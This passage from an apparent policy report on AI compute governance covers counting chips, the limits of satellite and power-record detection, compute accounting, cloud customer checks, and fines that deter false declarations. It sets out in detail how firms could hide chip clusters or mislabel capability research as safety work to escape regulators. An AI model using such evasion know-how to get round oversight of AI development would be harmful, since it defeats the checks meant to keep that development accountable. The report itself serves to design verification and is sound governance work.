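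An untraced chip is not necessarily hidden. Besides the 1.12 million in China, the untraced chips include 3.36 million that belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI cannot assign. Epoch AI puts Tesla in the "Other" category of its charts, although Tesla has published a figure of 120,000 H100-equivalents. The 85 percent of chips outside the identified facilities are not missing either, since Epoch AI looked only for sites large enough to verify from public sources.

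Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit holds only if the production estimate is right and none of the chips assigned to known companies are in undeclared buildings.

Outsiders can estimate a firm's fleet much more closely if the firm publishes good data. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has disclosed its number of GPUs and its power capacity in its stock-market filings. Epoch AI estimates that it had 520,000 GPUs at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 507,000 to 534,000. At assumed rental prices and 80 percent utilisation, the chips it had in service should have earned about 4.93 billion dollars that year, and CoreWeave reported 5.1 billion. Even a match this close leaves some room for omissions, since the gap is about 3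 percent, and 3 percent of CoreWeave's fleet is about 16,000 GPUs. A regulator could apply this revenue check to any firm that rents out chips, but not to chips a firm uses itself.

### Looking for the buildings

Satellite images require no cooperation from the firm or its government. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for facilities above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, it would be closer to 7,000. Analysts can recognise such a site by its cooling equipment. Ten megawatts of chips fit into about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

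The limit of 10 megawatts is based on a single study. Joshua Clymer's 2025 image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to locate the limit precisely. The sample presumably also consisted of data centres that somebody already knew about, so it is weak evidence about sites whose owners tried to hide them. Intelligence agencies, however, may be able to find smaller sites than open research can.

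The table shows how the visible signs fade, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and how long each facility would need to perform 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What it resembles | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Other large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters | 29 days |
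| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Ordinary mid-size businesses | 8 years |

A facility at the edge of detection could therefore exceed the lower of the common legal thresholds within a month. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten review would begin monitoring at 16 H100s, far too few for an analyst to detect in a satellite image. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of a building, and the flights need permission.

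Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt data centre, because its load stays steady day and night while most commercial buildings use less at night, but it could not tell from the load alone whether the site was running AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could work through a list of that length, although cryptocurrency mines and factories would add to it. At 1 megawatt, a data centre's load is already similar in size to that of a large hospital or a cold store. Above 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of US businesses have loads of that size. Utility records also miss sites that generate their own power.

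Satellite images and electricity records can each reveal facilities that the other misses. Suppose images miss 30 percent of a certain class of facility and electricity records miss 40 percent. If the misses are independent, only 12 percent of the facilities escape both. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, which is reasonable when nobody is hiding anything. But an owner who wants to hide a site will try to evade both methods, so far more than 12 percent of deliberately concealed sites could escape. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that determined owners might hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

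Permits, company documents and sales records also work best for large sites. Epoch AI used permits and company documents alongside satellite images to confirm details of the facilities it identified. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smaller facilities leave fewer traces, but give no minimum size for this kind of evidence. A new campus needs construction permits and a grid connection, but a firm that puts a few racks into an existing building may need neither.

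Much of this analysis concerns hostile states. A national regulator is in a better position because it can require utilities and permit offices to hand over records, and a firm cannot close the airspace above its buildings. But these advantages end at the border, and a firm can own or rent chips abroad.

### People who know about the chips

Baker and colleagues give whistleblowers and staff interviews a larger role than satellite images, which they regard only as a supplement. Whistleblower and interview programmes need no new technology, and employees can report a secret data centre as well as the misuse of a known one. How well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are to the firm.

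Suppose that each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. With *n* such people, the chance that at least one reports it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each person who knew about a hidden site had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would report it is 63 percent for 100 people and 10 percent for 10 people. If legal protection and rewards raised each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance for 10 people would be 40 percent. Small sites employ few people, so whistleblowing is less likely to expose them, though neither Baker and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten name a facility size at which it stops working.

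Employees can report an omission only if they recognise it. A technician who maintains 5,000 chips in a rented hall has no reason to suspect that the firm has not declared them. A regulator could therefore require firms to show their staff the list of declared sites, in confidence if necessary.

### Working out the balance

A regulator can also look for missing chips by arithmetic:

chips produced − chips retired = chips declared + chips unaccounted for

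With accurate records, this balance would reveal that chips were missing, though not where they were.

An error of 1 percent in a total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents is about 200,000. A very large data centre of that size could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two weeks at 40 percent utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene campus, one of the largest sites, held about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. A balance accurate to 1 percent could therefore reveal a missing campus the size of Abilene, but not one 40 percent as large.

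Present estimates are far less accurate than that. Most of the figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Some of these errors cancel out when Epoch AI adds the figures, but a mistake that affects many figures does not. The data also leave out smaller chip designers and do not subtract retired chips.

Outside estimates of a company's chip count can be far off, as they were for Trainium2, an AI chip Amazon designed for its own data centres. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million of these chips by the end of 2025 (plausible range 2 million to 3 million). Epoch AI adopted a figure of 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed that total. The difference of 1.1 million chips is equivalent to about 730,000 H100s, or 3.6 percent of the world total. A regulator using the earlier estimate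 might have accused Amazon of hiding chips that it had never deployed. Because the correction came from Amazon, a regulator could not use it as an independent check on Amazon's declaration.

Delivery times can create a gap between the supplier's count and the buyer's even when both report honestly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is more than 150,000 a week. If Broadcom records a chip when it ships and Google records it four weeks later, when it is running, about 600,000 H100-equivalents will be missing from Google's count at any time. The balance therefore needs a separate entry for chips in storage and in transit.

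Firms also need to provide evidence that chips have been retired. At the supercomputing study's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 90,000 of 20.2 million chips would leave service annually. If firms could write chips off without proof of destruction, they could attribute that many missing chips to retirement every year.

A balance by serial number would avoid most of these errors. The manufacturer would list every chip it ships, and each would have to appear in a declaration, a destruction record or a list of goods in storage or transit. The regulator could ask the last recorded owner about any chip that appeared in none of these. Drawing up the balance for one firm at a time also helps, because 1 percent of a firm's fleet is far fewer chips than 1 percent of the world's.

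### Gaps that investigators have found

A press investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows how a balance for one firm can work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 is more than a third of the imports. This gap is hard to attribute to counting errors alone, and it gives investigators specific questions to ask the company. It does not prove the reporting's insinuation that the chips went to China, because some could have been in storage or at other sites.

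Epoch AI used such cases to estimate how many chips smugglers had taken into China. Publicly alleged cases totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then had to guess what share of all smuggling had come to light, and its median guess was about a quarter. It combined the result with a separate estimate based on the number of Chinese dealers and their sales. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world's stock, and a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

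The interval is wide largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. If all the alleged cases were true and made up 80 percent of all smuggling, the total would be about 375,000 H100-equivalents, but if they made up only 10 percent, it would be 3 million. Most of the smuggled chips seem to have passed through server builders and smaller Asian cloud companies, so they are probably among the 3.36 million that Epoch AI could not assign. At the median estimate, they would make up about a fifth of that group.

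Customs records provide another comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but two countries' trade statistics often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country. These figures also measure the value of servers, not the number of chips.

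### Nuclear and chemical precedents

Nuclear inspectors have drawn up similar balances for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares the material a facility started with and received with what it shipped and still has, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb. At a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. The agency therefore also relies on cameras, seals and inspections.

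In one respect, chips are easier to account for than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them exactly, whereas measuring plutonium in solution always involves some error.

In other respects chips are harder to control. Nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can find in dust samples, whereas an unplugged chip leaves no such traces. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but the number of chips needed to reach a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. Nuclear material is mostly confined to licensed sites, while companies all over the world buy AI chips for ordinary business and rent them to customers on other continents.

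A country can account accurately for all the nuclear material it declares and still run a secret weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared material before the 1991 Gulf War, but inspectors uncovered the country's large secret weapons programme only after the war. In 1997, the agency adopted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. A compute regulator that inspects only declared data centres could likewise miss chips held elsewhere.

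The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors then spent years pursuing gaps and inconsistencies in its declaration. Violations are easier to prove under the convention than they would be under a chip register. Members may not keep any chemical weapons, so a single undeclared weapon proves a violation, whereas an undeclared chip would do so only if the law required its owner to register it.

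Members of the convention can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site in another member state, although none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Baker and colleagues point out that authorities may presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or may make the refusal itself an offence. A compute regulator cannot search every building for undeclared chips, but it could demand entry when satellite images, power records or an employee's report suggest that a particular building holds some, and penalise a firm that refuses.

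## Showing how declared chips are used

A regulator with a complete and accurate list of a firm's chips still does not know how the firm uses them. The same 100,000 H100s can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Training thresholds apply only to some uses, so the regulator also needs to know which jobs ran and how large they were.

Firms publish little about how they use their chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic runs its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split between uses. It spent 8.95 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27 percent of that went to serving paying customers and at most another 7 percent to free users, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use. Anthropic has estimated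 that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute, but Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that this figure is based on best-effort labels for a single week.

### What a cloud provider knows

A company that rents chips to a developer knows how many the developer uses and for how long, because it bills for them. These records are useful evidence because the developer would need the supplier's help to misreport its use. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to identify large customers, keep records of their use and report those that match a high-risk profile. Banks already follow similar "know your customer" rules. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can also cut off a customer at any time.

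*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that cloud providers can probably develop ways to tell large-scale training from inference, and to work out how much computation a job used, from the billing and technical data they already hold. But without seeing a customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently verify what data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

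Avellar and Grunewald rate four checks on customers, using the same scales as for their location checks.

| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough identity checks | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Independent audits of the identity checks | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's line of business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
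| Audits of the compute allotted to each customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Avellar and Grunewald designed the identity checks for companies that export chips, but a cloud provider could follow the same steps. It would collect the names of a customer's owners, subsidiaries and directors, ask about the intended use, and screen everyone against government lists of restricted parties. A customer with a complicated enough ownership structure may still pass, especially if the screening database is out of date. A company can also avoid scrutiny in an audit by not reporting the customers who cross the threshold. Avellar and Grunewald would look for such gaps by matching exporters' reports against licences and shipment records, and an auditor checking a cloud provider could use invoices.

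Comparing a customer's compute use with its line of business might reveal a biology laboratory that rents far more compute than its work seems to need, but it would not reveal a front company whose stated business justifies heavy use.

Audits of allotted compute, or provisioning audits, are the most directly relevant to capacity. Avellar and Grunewald see a use for them if the United States ever limits how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to non-US customers. Suppose a provider has 100,000 chips, rents 40,000, 30,000 and 15,000 to three customers, and says that 5,000 are spare. The auditor would ask about the missing 10,000. It could also compare the contracts with the logs of the software that assigns chips to jobs, to check whether any customer used more than it had officially rented.

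A developer can get around all these checks by dividing a training run among several providers, each of which sees only its own part. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to cooperate with one another and with the government. A regulator that received every provider's report could add up the parts if the identity checks had shown that the customers were the same firm.

A provider's report is much weaker evidence when the provider and the developer belong to the same company. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape the rules by calling its use internal. That would bring Google's data centres under the rules, but Google would still be reporting on itself if its cloud business reported on Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so outside companies can report on their use, although those companies earn a great deal of money from the two firms.

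### From a bill to a FLOP count

Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that they can convert chip-hours into operations:

computation = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips.

Suppose a customer uses 20,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, at 35 percent utilisation. The job performs

10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 5.2 × 10⁶ × 20,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

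The provider knows the chip model, the number of chips and the rental period. It may not know the utilisation, but it often doesn't need to. At full utilisation, the job would have reached 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the customer would have needed about 96 percent utilisation to pass 10²⁶, which no real training run achieves. To stay below 10²⁵, the chips would have had to run at less than 10 percent utilisation. The provider can therefore be fairly confident that the job falls between the two common thresholds.

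The number format could change this conclusion. If the customer used 8-bit numbers, the peak rate would double, and about 48 percent utilisation would be enough to pass 10²⁶. The bill would also be the same whether the customer trained a model for 60 days or served users, so the provider has to classify the job before anyone applies a training threshold to it.

### Compute accounting in a data centre

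A firm that runs its own data centres has no outside supplier to vouch for it, but it can let a verifier inspect its accounts. In compute accounting, the verifier compares the computation the chips could have done, or did, with the uses the firm has declared. Scher and Thiergart describe the final step as an argument that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation to have occurred.

The verifier first estimates the total chip-hours used, which cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by the hours in the period. Baker and colleagues propose refining this estimate with power meters and other sensors outside the chips, so the verifier does not have to trust the chips' own software. For example, chips that drew little power for a month cannot have been training a large model during that time.

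The verifier then checks the declared jobs by repeating parts of them. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints. The verifier can start from one checkpoint, run the same code on the same data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the firm had invented the job or described it falsely, the results would probably differ.

As with counting chips, checking a sample is enough. Suppose the 60-day job above consists of 10,000 segments, and the firm has falsified 5 percent of them. Repeating 59 segments chosen at random gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. The whole job took 28.8 million chip-hours, so repeating 59 segments would take about 170,000 chip-hours, or about one week on 1,000 chips.

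Finally, the verifier subtracts the compute used by verified jobs from the total. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The firm has to account for two thirds of that to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and about 97 percent to rule out one of 10²⁵. But a firm that leaves 3 percent unexplained every quarter has about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained after a year, and it could have used all of that to train one model.

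When a job is re-run, chips often add numbers in a slightly different order and round them differently, so the verifier has to accept results that are close but not identical. A firm could also write code and data that disguise a forbidden calculation as part of a permitted job, and an exact re-run would reproduce the disguise. Baker and colleagues list tests for such code and data among the open research problems.

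Someone also has to provide the computers for the re-run. Scher and Thiergart want a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, and they call this "a tall order" for rival states. A national regulator and a company might manage with a small, locked cluster that an auditor controls in the company's building.

### Why an honest account may not balance

Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the verifier's measurements suggest that the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The developer may have calculated its figure from the size of the model and the amount of training data. This gives the number of operations that the training method requires, but chips often repeat some of them. To save memory, developers commonly discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can add about a third. If crashes then force the developer to repeat an eighth of the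 work, the total is

10²⁵ × 4/3 × 9/8 = 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could also be a second, undeclared run half the size of the first. Baker and colleagues treat duplicated operations as a practical problem that compute accounting has to solve. The verifier could re-run a few segments with the developer's code and count the operations to confirm the recalculation, then ask for the crash logs. A regulator should also say in advance whether repeated operations count, because this run would exceed a threshold of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP only if they do.

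A dishonest firm could hide other uses of its chips by claiming that a declared job ran less efficiently than it did. At 40 percent utilisation, 20,000 H100s need about 14 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, but at 25 percent they need 23. A firm that achieves 40 percent and claims 25 could therefore use the chips for something else for almost nine days. To catch this, the verifier needs to know how efficiently the job could have run and how much power it should have drawn. Baker and colleagues also list working this out as an unsolved problem.

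### Protecting secrets with methods that exist now

Re-running a job requires the firm's code, data and model, which are among its most valuable secrets. The simplest way to protect them is to use an auditor who may see them but may tell the regulator only whether they support the declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests placing full-time auditors inside the organisations most likely to do forbidden research. Similarly, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher also considers having firms keep records of their computing jobs and hand over a selection on request. Firms would probably accept this more readily, but it gives weaker evidence.

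Cryptography can stop a firm from rewriting its records before an audit. Each day, the firm calculates a short digital fingerprint of its log, signs it and sends it to the regulator. The fingerprint does not reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match the log if anyone changed a single character. The regulator can therefore be sure that the log is the original, though the firm may have made false entries when it wrote the log. Scher suggests this kind of signed ledger for a firm's software code.

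These methods depend more on access and staff than on new technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections can often make up for missing technical tools. Avellar and Grunewald chose customer checks and provisioning audits because they expect both to be feasible within about a year.

### Methods that need more development

Secure hardware could reduce the need to trust auditors. Nvidia's data-centre chips already offer "confidential computing", which protects code and data while the chip is using them. A firm and a regulator could agree on a program that examines the firm's records under this protection and releases a single answer, such as whether a training run stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions for testing models to arrive soon, but doubted that existing chips would withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Heim and colleagues think cloud providers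 need further research before customers can prove detailed facts about their jobs this way.

Another proposal puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor would save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But in 2026, Scher wrote that verifying chip use would require significant research and development.

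A regulator could also limit what chips can do. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Chips that train a large model together must exchange updates for all its parameters. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that is a terabyte per exchange, whereas a written answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. The slow connections would therefore let the chips serve text but make large training runs very inefficient. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the firm's code, but new training methods that exchange less data would weaken it.

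The limit would not stop small experiments. Scher cites a study of the new algorithms used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithms. One group of 128 chips could run sixteen such experiments at once. Compute accounting has the same problem, since 3 percent of a 100,000-chip fleet could run 375 at once. Researchers need more chips to test whether an idea still works at a large scale, and those tests are easier to notice.

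In principle, a firm could use a zero-knowledge proof instead of relying on trusted auditors or secure chips. This is a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. The firm might prove that it had trained a particular model in a certain number of steps while keeping the model and data secret. Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation itself, so the method is not yet practical for the largest training runs. The proof would also cover only the declared job, so the verifier would still need compute accounting to find out what the other chips were doing.

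Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the approaches they describe need years of research before anyone can use them. Baker and colleagues doubt current network monitors and power sensors as much as they doubt the chips' own security features. Both groups were writing about hostile states, so a regulator dealing with an ordinary company could probably start with less secure versions of these methods.

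### Telling safety research from capability research

To enforce a training threshold, a regulator mainly has to distinguish training from inference. Some proposals also require it to know the purpose of the research. For example, OpenAI promised in 2023 to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then for aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. Counting OpenAI's chips could not have shown whether it kept that promise.

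Gan models a regulator that wants an AI laboratory to do more safety research and must decide where the compute should come from. The laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, which makes models more powerful, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. In one version, moving 9.8 percentage points from serving customers to safety research raises the safety share to 14.8 percent and lowers the probability that people lose control of AI from 75 to about 58 percent. These probabilities follow from another group's illustrative scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates.

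The model assumes that the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute. Gan writes that enforcement requires a meaningful distinction between inference, safety research and capability research, but does not model a laboratory that mislabels its work. The consequences are easy to work out from the model's own formulas. Suppose the laboratory takes the 9.8 points from customers, calls them safety research and spends them on capability research, whose share rises to 59.8 percent. Research speed in the model grows with the square root of this share, so progress becomes about 9 percent faster:

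√(59.8 / 50) ≈ 1.09.

Customers would give up the same share of compute as under honest compliance, although faster progress would bring them better models sooner. Safety research would gain nothing, and the regulator would record the laboratory as compliant.

Monitoring chip activity would probably not expose the false label, because safety researchers and capability researchers both train models and run experiments on them. Even inference is ambiguous, because a laboratory's models may be answering paying customers or helping its own staff with research, though a regulator could compare the share used by customers with invoices. Scher notes that a ban on all new training would be much easier to check from chip activity than most realistic restrictions on research.

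Someone therefore has to look at the research itself. Scher suggests that laboratories register their plans in advance, and that an AI system review their code and report only possible violations to human inspectors. Registration would mostly prevent accidental breaches, and reviewers may struggle to predict what a project will lead to. With automated review, inspectors would have to confirm that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

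Accurate labels do not entirely solve the problem, because the same work can serve both safety and capability. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful. Gan models a regulator that must fix the shares before it knows how safety research works. If safety work does not advance capability, the probability of catastrophe under the fixed rule is at most 0.15 percentage points higher than under the best rule an informed regulator could have chosen. If safety work does advance capability, the difference can reach 5.9 points. Such work slows progress less and customers lose less from it, so an informed regulator would have required more of it.

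In Gan's main case, finding out beforehand whether safety work also advances capability would remove this 5.9-point difference, while finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. A regulator that asks for a safety share should therefore also ask which safety projects are likely to make models more capable.

Laboratories would need better records to show what share of their compute goes to safety. Gan quotes Anthropic's filing, in which the company says it plans and assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". To support a claim about its safety share, a firm would have to label each job when it starts and keep the label with the job's chip-hours, so that an auditor could later compare the label with the job's code.

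## Making truthful reports worth a firm's while

Inspectors, employees and outside records give a regulator some chance of discovering a false declaration. Whether that chance keeps a firm honest depends on how much the firm gains by lying and how much it loses if the regulator finds out.

### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a firm gains *G* from a false declaration. The regulator discovers the lie with probability *p*, and the firm then pays *F*. The lie costs the firm *pF* on average, so a firm that cares only about money reports truthfully if

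*pF* ≥ *G*.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, apply the same reasoning to harmful acts in general. A high fine with few inspections deters as well as a low fine with many, and costs less to enforce. The best fine is therefore the largest possible, which in their model is everything the offender owns.

Real laws usually stop well short of that. Take a cap of 3 percent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as in the European Union's AI Act. Suppose a firm gains €500 million from a false declaration, perhaps because it avoids a delay to a new model. If its turnover is €70 billion, it risks a fine of up to €2.1 billion, and the regulator needs a chance of discovery of at least

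500 / 2,100 ≈ 24 percent.

For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent of turnover is only €3 million, so the €15 million limit applies. If the firm gained €500 million from a false report, it would keep €485 million even if the regulator were certain to catch it, so no audit rate could deter it. For the same gain, this is true of every firm with a turnover below about €16.7 billion. A young AI developer could easily fall below that threshold, because it may have raised far more from investors than it earns from customers.

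The probability *p* is the chance of discovery, which can be much lower than the chance of an inspection. If inspectors find hidden chips in only one visit out of ten, inspecting every firm gives a *p* of 10 percent, which is too low to deter even the firm with €70 billion. But if the €500 million is the total gain from five years of concealment, a 5.3 percent chance of discovery each year is enough, because it gives about a 24 percent chance over the whole period.

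### Sanctions other than fines

A regulator can also make the firm give up what it gained. A liar then loses *F* + *G* when the regulator catches it, and the necessary chance of discovery falls to

*p* ≥ *G* / (*F* + *G*).

| Annual turnover | Largest fine | Chance of discovery needed, fine only | Chance needed if the firm also gives up the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| €70 billion | €2.1 billion | 24 percent | 19 percent |
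| €20 billion | €600 million | 83 percent | 45 percent |
| €10 billion | €300 million | No chance is enough | 63 percent |
| €100 million | €15 million | No chance is enough | 97 percent |

Deterring the smallest firm becomes possible in principle, but it would require discovering 97 percent of false declarations, which no regulator will do. A court can also take a firm's profits but can't recover some other gains, such as a six-month lead over a competitor.

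Suspending the firm's business may be a stronger threat. If a suspension would cost the small firm €1 billion on top of the fine, the chance of discovery needed to deter lying is 49 percent. But a regulator may hesitate to shut down a service that many customers rely on. If the firm thinks that only one discovery in four would lead to a suspension, it expects to lose €265 million when caught, and lying is profitable again.

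Personal penalties work differently because the executive who signs the declaration weighs the risk of prison against a bonus or promotion, not against the firm's €500 million. The risk of prison remains even when the firm cannot afford a fine.

The fine for a false report should grow with the number of undeclared chips, rather than being set at the maximum for every falsehood. If the fine were the same for hiding 1,000 chips as for hiding 100,000, a firm that had already hidden 1,000 would face no larger fine for hiding more.

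### Which declarations to audit

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when an audit is worth paying for. In his model, one party to a contract privately learns how much it has, and the other can find out only through a costly audit. They agree in advance which announcements will trigger an audit. All announcements that don't trigger one must require the same payment, because otherwise the informed party would choose the announcement with the lowest payment. The best contract sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when the informed party claims to have too little to pay it. Bonds work much like this, since a company pays its lenders a fixed sum and outsiders go through its books only if it declares bankruptcy.

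A safety regulator is in a similar position because firms want to look small, so it can accept large declarations and audit small ones. The three firms in the earlier example have 20,000, 60,000 and 100,000 chips and owe duties of 100 dollars a year per declared chip. Suppose the fine for a false declaration is 40 million dollars and, for now, that an inspection always finds hidden chips. The largest firm would save 8 million dollars by declaring 20,000 chips, so the regulator has to inspect 20 percent of such declarations to remove the gain. It would save 4 million by declaring 60,000, so those declarations need a 10 percent inspection rate. Declarations of 100,000 need no inspection because no firm gains by falsely declaring that many. The regulator makes an average of 0.3 inspections a year across the three firms, half as many as if it inspected them all at the 20 percent rate.

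These audits are random, whereas Townsend's main contract requires an audit after every low announcement. He also shows that random audits can leave both parties better off.

When firms want to exaggerate, the regulator should check high figures. In *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, Baron and Besanko (1984) model a firm that can charge higher prices if it reports high costs. The best policy in their model is to audit high reports and order a refund if actual costs are lower than expected.

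Outside evidence can further reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose that satellite images and power records make 80 percent of false declarations look suspicious, but only 10 percent of honest ones. The regulator can then catch 24 percent of the liars by inspecting 30 percent of the suspicious cases, which means inspecting only 3 percent of honest firms. With purely random inspections, it would have to inspect 24 percent of them. The regulator should still inspect some firms at random, or firms will learn what raises suspicion and avoid it.

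Auditing small declarations places most of the burden on small honest firms. Townsend also assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, but counting declared chips does not reveal undeclared ones. If the scheme works, inspectors find no violations. A government looking for savings may then cut the inspections, which makes lying profitable again.

### Lower penalties for firms that confess

Kaplow and Shavell add self-reporting to the deterrence model. An offender that confesses pays a smaller, certain penalty instead of risking a large one. With a 24 percent chance of discovery and a fine of €2.1 billion, a firm that stays silent expects to pay about €504 million, so it will confess if the penalty for confessing is no higher than that. If the penalty is set at that amount, confessing costs the firm as much as staying silent does on average, so lying is deterred as well as it would be without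 the option to confess.

The regulator saves money because it does not have to look for violations that firms report themselves. Suppose it would normally inspect 24 percent of 200 firms, or 48. If 40 firms confess, it needs to inspect only 24 percent of the other 160, or about 38. Firms that dislike risk also benefit from knowing what they will pay. Kaplow and Shavell note that self-reporting also reduces the need for prison sentences, although its advantages can disappear under some methods of enforcement.

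Too large a discount for confessing encourages lying. If the penalty after confession were only €100 million, a firm could gain €500 million from a false declaration, confess and keep €400 million. The regulator should also offer the lower penalty only to firms that come forward before they learn of an investigation. Otherwise, a firm that knows inspectors are coming would confess at the last moment and save about €1.6 billion.

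In the basic model, an offence either happened or did not, so the regulator can leave a firm alone once it has confessed. But a firm with 50,000 hidden chips could confess to 10,000, hoping to avoid questions about the rest. A compute regulator should therefore keep inspecting firms that confess, even though this reduces the savings.

Self-reporting also depends on the chance of discovery. If that chance is only 5 percent, staying silent costs the firm €105 million on average, and it will not pay more than that to confess. A lower penalty for confessing is still useful for honest mistakes, such as a subsidiary's cluster that head office overlooked, because without it the firm might hide the mistake.

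### Letting firms choose their obligations

A regulator can also offer firms a choice of obligations, designed so that different firms pick different ones. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) studies a regulator that does not know a monopolist's production costs. In the paper's solution, the firm reports its costs, and both the price it may charge and the subsidy it receives depend on that report.

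Suppose a firm's cost is either 6 or 10 per unit, and the regulator pays whatever cost the firm reports. A firm with a cost of 6 can report 10 and make a profit of 4 on each unit. To get a truthful report, the regulator has to let this firm earn as much by reporting 6. If firms that report 10 produce 100 units, the low-cost firm must earn a profit of 400. The regulator can reduce that profit to 240 by asking firms that report 10 for only 60 units, but consumers then get less from firms whose costs really are high.

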